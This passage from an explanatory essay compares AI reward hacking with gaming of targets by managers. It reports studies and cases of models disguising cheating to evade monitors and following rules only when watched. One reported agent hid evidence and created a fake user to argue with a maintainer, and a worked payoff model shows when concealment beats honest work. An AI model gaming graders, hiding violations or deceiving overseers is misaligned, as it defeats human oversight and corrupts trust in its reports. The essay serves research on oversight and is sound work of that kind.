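- *Extremal*: pressure on the measure pushes matters into conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
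- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure or responds badly to an incentive.

Gaming that shifts elsewhere is an adversarial failure of a measure, but measures can also fail in other ways without any such shift. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of a million answers, it will tend to keep one that the scorer overrates, even if nothing in training favoured fooling the scorer. So when a model's work gets worse after a patch, the cause may not be gaming that has shifted elsewhere.

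Models have only recently become capable enough for adversarial gaming to matter much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set it aside because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough for such strategies, but warned that this could change. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human ratings, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

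Christiano's main example was an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing, based on Anthropic's Claude. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid the evidence and created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. This supports the fourth premise, because the agent found ways round an overseer. It doesn't show displacement, since nobody compared the agent with one that had faced no obstacle.

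### When hiding pays better than honest work

The remaining premise, about what the agent gains from hiding, is where models and managers can differ most. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, treats a patch as a form of selection, like selection in evolution, and asks when it favours concealment. A small example gives the idea. Suppose a successful cheat earns a model 1 and an honest attempt earns $s$ on average. A monitor catches open cheating with probability $d$ and disguised cheating with a lower probability $h$. Getting caught costs $p$, and the disguise costs $k$ in extra work. The average rewards are

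$$\text{open: } 1-dp, \qquad \text{disguised: } 1-k-hp, \qquad \text{honest: } s.$$

Disguised cheating earns more than open cheating when $k < (d-h)p$, that is, when the disguise lowers the reward by less than the penalty it avoids. Suppose $d = 0.9$, $h = 0.2$, $k = 0.1$ and $p = 1$. Without a penalty, open cheating earns 1, the most of any option. With the penalty, it earns 0.1 and disguised cheating earns 0.7. A model that can solve 80% of the problems now does best by working honestly, while one that can solve half of them does best by cheating in disguise. The same penalty therefore restores honest work on easy problems and causes displacement on hard ones, as Hochberg also finds.

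When a problem has no solution, $s$ is zero, and the monitor has to catch more than 90% of disguised cheating to deter it. Hochberg similarly finds that deterrence on unsolvable tasks requires near-certain detection if cheating and concealment take little effort. A bigger penalty can make up for a weaker monitor. If $p$ is 10, catching just over 9% is enough. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that AI developers have more freedom to use large penalties than employers do. An employee has limited wealth to lose and can refuse a job with ruinous fines, but a developer writes the penalties into the model's training objective. Rare audits can then deter every type of agent, if the evidence survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will come. If the disguise is perfect, $h$ is zero and the size of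 the penalty makes no difference.

Practice may lower both $h$ and $k$. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, warns that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Baum considers improving the monitor useful, but sees it as a continuing contest in which even one loss may be too many for developers.

Hochberg identifies two remedies that don't always favour concealment: withdrawing the reward for cheating, and rewarding a model for honestly reporting that it can't solve a problem. In the example, a reward of 0.75 for such a report would beat disguised cheating, but it would also favour giving up on problems the model could solve 70% of the time. The veterans' clinics had no equivalent, since a director who admitted a staff shortage still missed the target.

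### A reward in force and a habit that outlasts it

People often use the argument to support two different claims. The first is that while a flawed reward is still in use, the model learns a new exploit when developers penalise an old one. The second is that after training has ended, a tendency the model learned appears in situations the training didn't cover.

The institutional evidence is directly relevant to the first claim, because a hospital target also stays in force after an audit. The experience of customs inspectors and tax authorities suggests looking for a close substitute that nobody checks. The institutional evidence is only loosely relevant to the second claim. The closest human case would be a manager who learned to falsify records under a target and kept doing it in a job that had none, but none of the hospital, school or enforcement studies followed anyone into such a job.

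The claims also imply different remedies. A better scoring rule can help during training, but changing the rule afterwards has no effect on a model whose parameters are fixed. Developers then have to retrain it, on more varied situations or in a different way, or restrict where people use it.

Reward-seeking, a tendency that a model could learn, would bring the two claims closer together. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking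 a promise to a supervisor.

They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Training had made the model's honesty depend more on what the documents said the grader rewarded. These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

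After training, a reward-seeking model would still act as if it were being rewarded for its score whenever it believed a grader was present. The evidence about managers would then be more relevant to it than to a model with a fixed bad habit. Safety training might also teach it only what graders reward in particular settings, which is one possible explanation for Anthropic's finding that training on test-like dilemmas improved results on the tests but not on the wider audits. When the model believed no grader was present, its behaviour would be hard to predict from either the scoring rule or the developers' intentions.

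*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that ordinary training tends to produce something similar. It compares a model that always follows the rules with models that follow them only where someone would notice a violation. Where no one would notice, the conditional models break the rules and get extra reward, so training favours them. Repeated rounds strengthen the effect, because developers train away the violations they notice and keep rewarding the ones they miss.

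The strength of this effect depends on how often models can gain reward in training by breaking a rule unnoticed. If they rarely can, the outcome depends more on whichever policy is easier to learn, and that is uncertain. Always following the rules is simpler, since it requires no judgement about who is watching. But models can often already tell when someone is testing them, so following the rules only when watched may be easy to learn too.

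### Where models and managers differ

The most important difference between a model and a manager is that training changes the agent. An audit makes falsification riskier for a hospital manager but leaves her wanting the same figure. A penalty in training adjusts the parameters that produce all of the model's behaviour. This can reduce displacement, as when a penalty for editing files also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems. It can also increase displacement if the model learns to check whether it is being monitored. Manheim and Garrabrant represent an incentive as adding the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goals. A manager's existing goals mostly stay the same, but further training can change a model's.

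Professional ethics restrain many managers from gaming. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. She walks round a vase in her path, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult norms outside their reward function. Language models since 2018 have learned a great deal about such norms from human writing, which makes them more like managers in this respect. But Baum notes that a model may explain a safety rule well when asked and still break it during a task.

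The English chief executives who feared dismissal had a strong reason to improve their figures by any means, but also a reason to avoid outright fraud. A model has no job to lose, so after training it lacks the pressure that makes a manager look for another way to game the targets when one is blocked. Any gaming that continues must come from what the model learned in training.

Some of a manager's colleagues report gaming, as happened at the veterans' clinics, and others copy it, which is how Harrison explains the waves of Soviet fraud. AI models that work in teams can also copy each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a single accepted cheat spread through teams of AI coding agents that seldom cheated when they worked alone. The agents often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason. Catching the first cheat may therefore prevent many others,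 which would be diffusion of benefits rather than displacement.

Developers can copy a model, rerun it and test it thousands of times, which helps the overseer. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one, much as researchers compared A&E figures with patient surveys. But every copy of a model has the same faults from the start, whereas a trick invented at one hospital stays there until others hear of it. Tests are also less useful if the model recognises them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told his audience AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

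Faster search makes displacement more likely, because a model can try more methods in an afternoon than a manager tries in a career. It may also make the result more harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Pushing the measure too far may merely be useless if very large gaps are extremely rare, but it can do harm if they are more common. An agent that searches more widely is more likely to reach cases with very large gaps.

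### Changing the agent instead of the incentives

Instead of policing, employers can hire people who care about what the target leaves out. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides a fixed budget between two goals, one measured well and the other badly. She knows more than her employer about what the money will achieve and what will move the measures. Strong rewards on the badly measured goal would encourage gaming, so the best contract mostly rewards the well-measured one, which shifts spending towards it. The employer can correct this by choosing a manager who cares more than the employer does about the badly measured goal.

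In the simplest version, where all the model's uncertain quantities vary equally, the best manager is one who would personally give the well-measured goal a share

$$\alpha = a^* - \frac{\rho_1-\rho_2}{3c+k}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the share the employer prefers, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are how closely the good and bad measures track real results. The costs of departing from the preferred split are $c$ for the manager and $k$ for the employer. Suppose a hospital board wants to spend half the budget on shorter waits, which it measures well ($\rho_1 = 0.9$), and half on follow-up care, which it measures badly ($\rho_2 = 0.1$). If $c$ and $k$ are both 1, the board should hire a manager who would spend only 30% on waits if left alone.

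| | Manager who agrees with the board | Manager who favours follow-up care |
|---|---|---|
| Own preferred share for waits | 50% | 30% |
| Reward rate on waits | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Reward rate on follow-up care | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average share spent on waits | 63% | 50% |

The biased manager spends what the board wants on average, with a weaker reward for follow-up care. The model doesn't include policing, but it suggests why the choice of manager might limit displacement. If auditors stopped her falsifying waiting times, she would be more reluctant than most to compensate by cancelling follow-up appointments. A manager who shares the employer's preferences is best if the manager knows nothing that the employer doesn't, or if the measures are either perfect or worthless.

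AI developers can't choose from a pool of applicants, but they can try to train the preferences they want. In an earlier version of the paper, Chaigneau and Sahuguet note that firms do this too, by training new staff and building a culture. The assumption that a manager's preferences stay fixed while the rewards operate is harder to apply to an AI model, because the rewards may gradually erode the model's preferences.

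*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this by giving models character training, which is meant to instil good principles, and then rewarding them for misbehaviour. After being rewarded for cheating on coding tasks, the models cheated on a very different set of text tasks about half as often as the comparison model, gpt-oss-20b, so some of the character training had evidently lasted. But when later training rewarded answering harmful requests, the models answered them, and their written reasoning included arguments that their rules didn't apply. A monitor could look for such arguments, though character training may make rule-breaking harder to spot after a model has learned to cheat.

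Researchers disagree about how far to rely on this kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic expect it to carry over when it teaches the reasons for good behaviour, and their results with ethical advice support this. Redwood Research objects that character training and similar methods have not overcome bad incentives on hard-to-check work. Redwood is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected those incentives. Training the same model with good and bad grading, each with and without character training, would help separate the effects of grading from those of character training.

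Christiano is more pessimistic about the long run than about patches in the next few years. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that the first lecture opened with a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which Christiano put at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That forecast depends on much more than displacement, including how quickly AI improves and whether governments slow it down.

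A model's record of good behaviour can't settle the disagreement about character training, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues distinguish them by making the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'. They changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the conflict in the instructions, partly because models can recognise a stated conflict as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 did so and submitted the code that users preferred.
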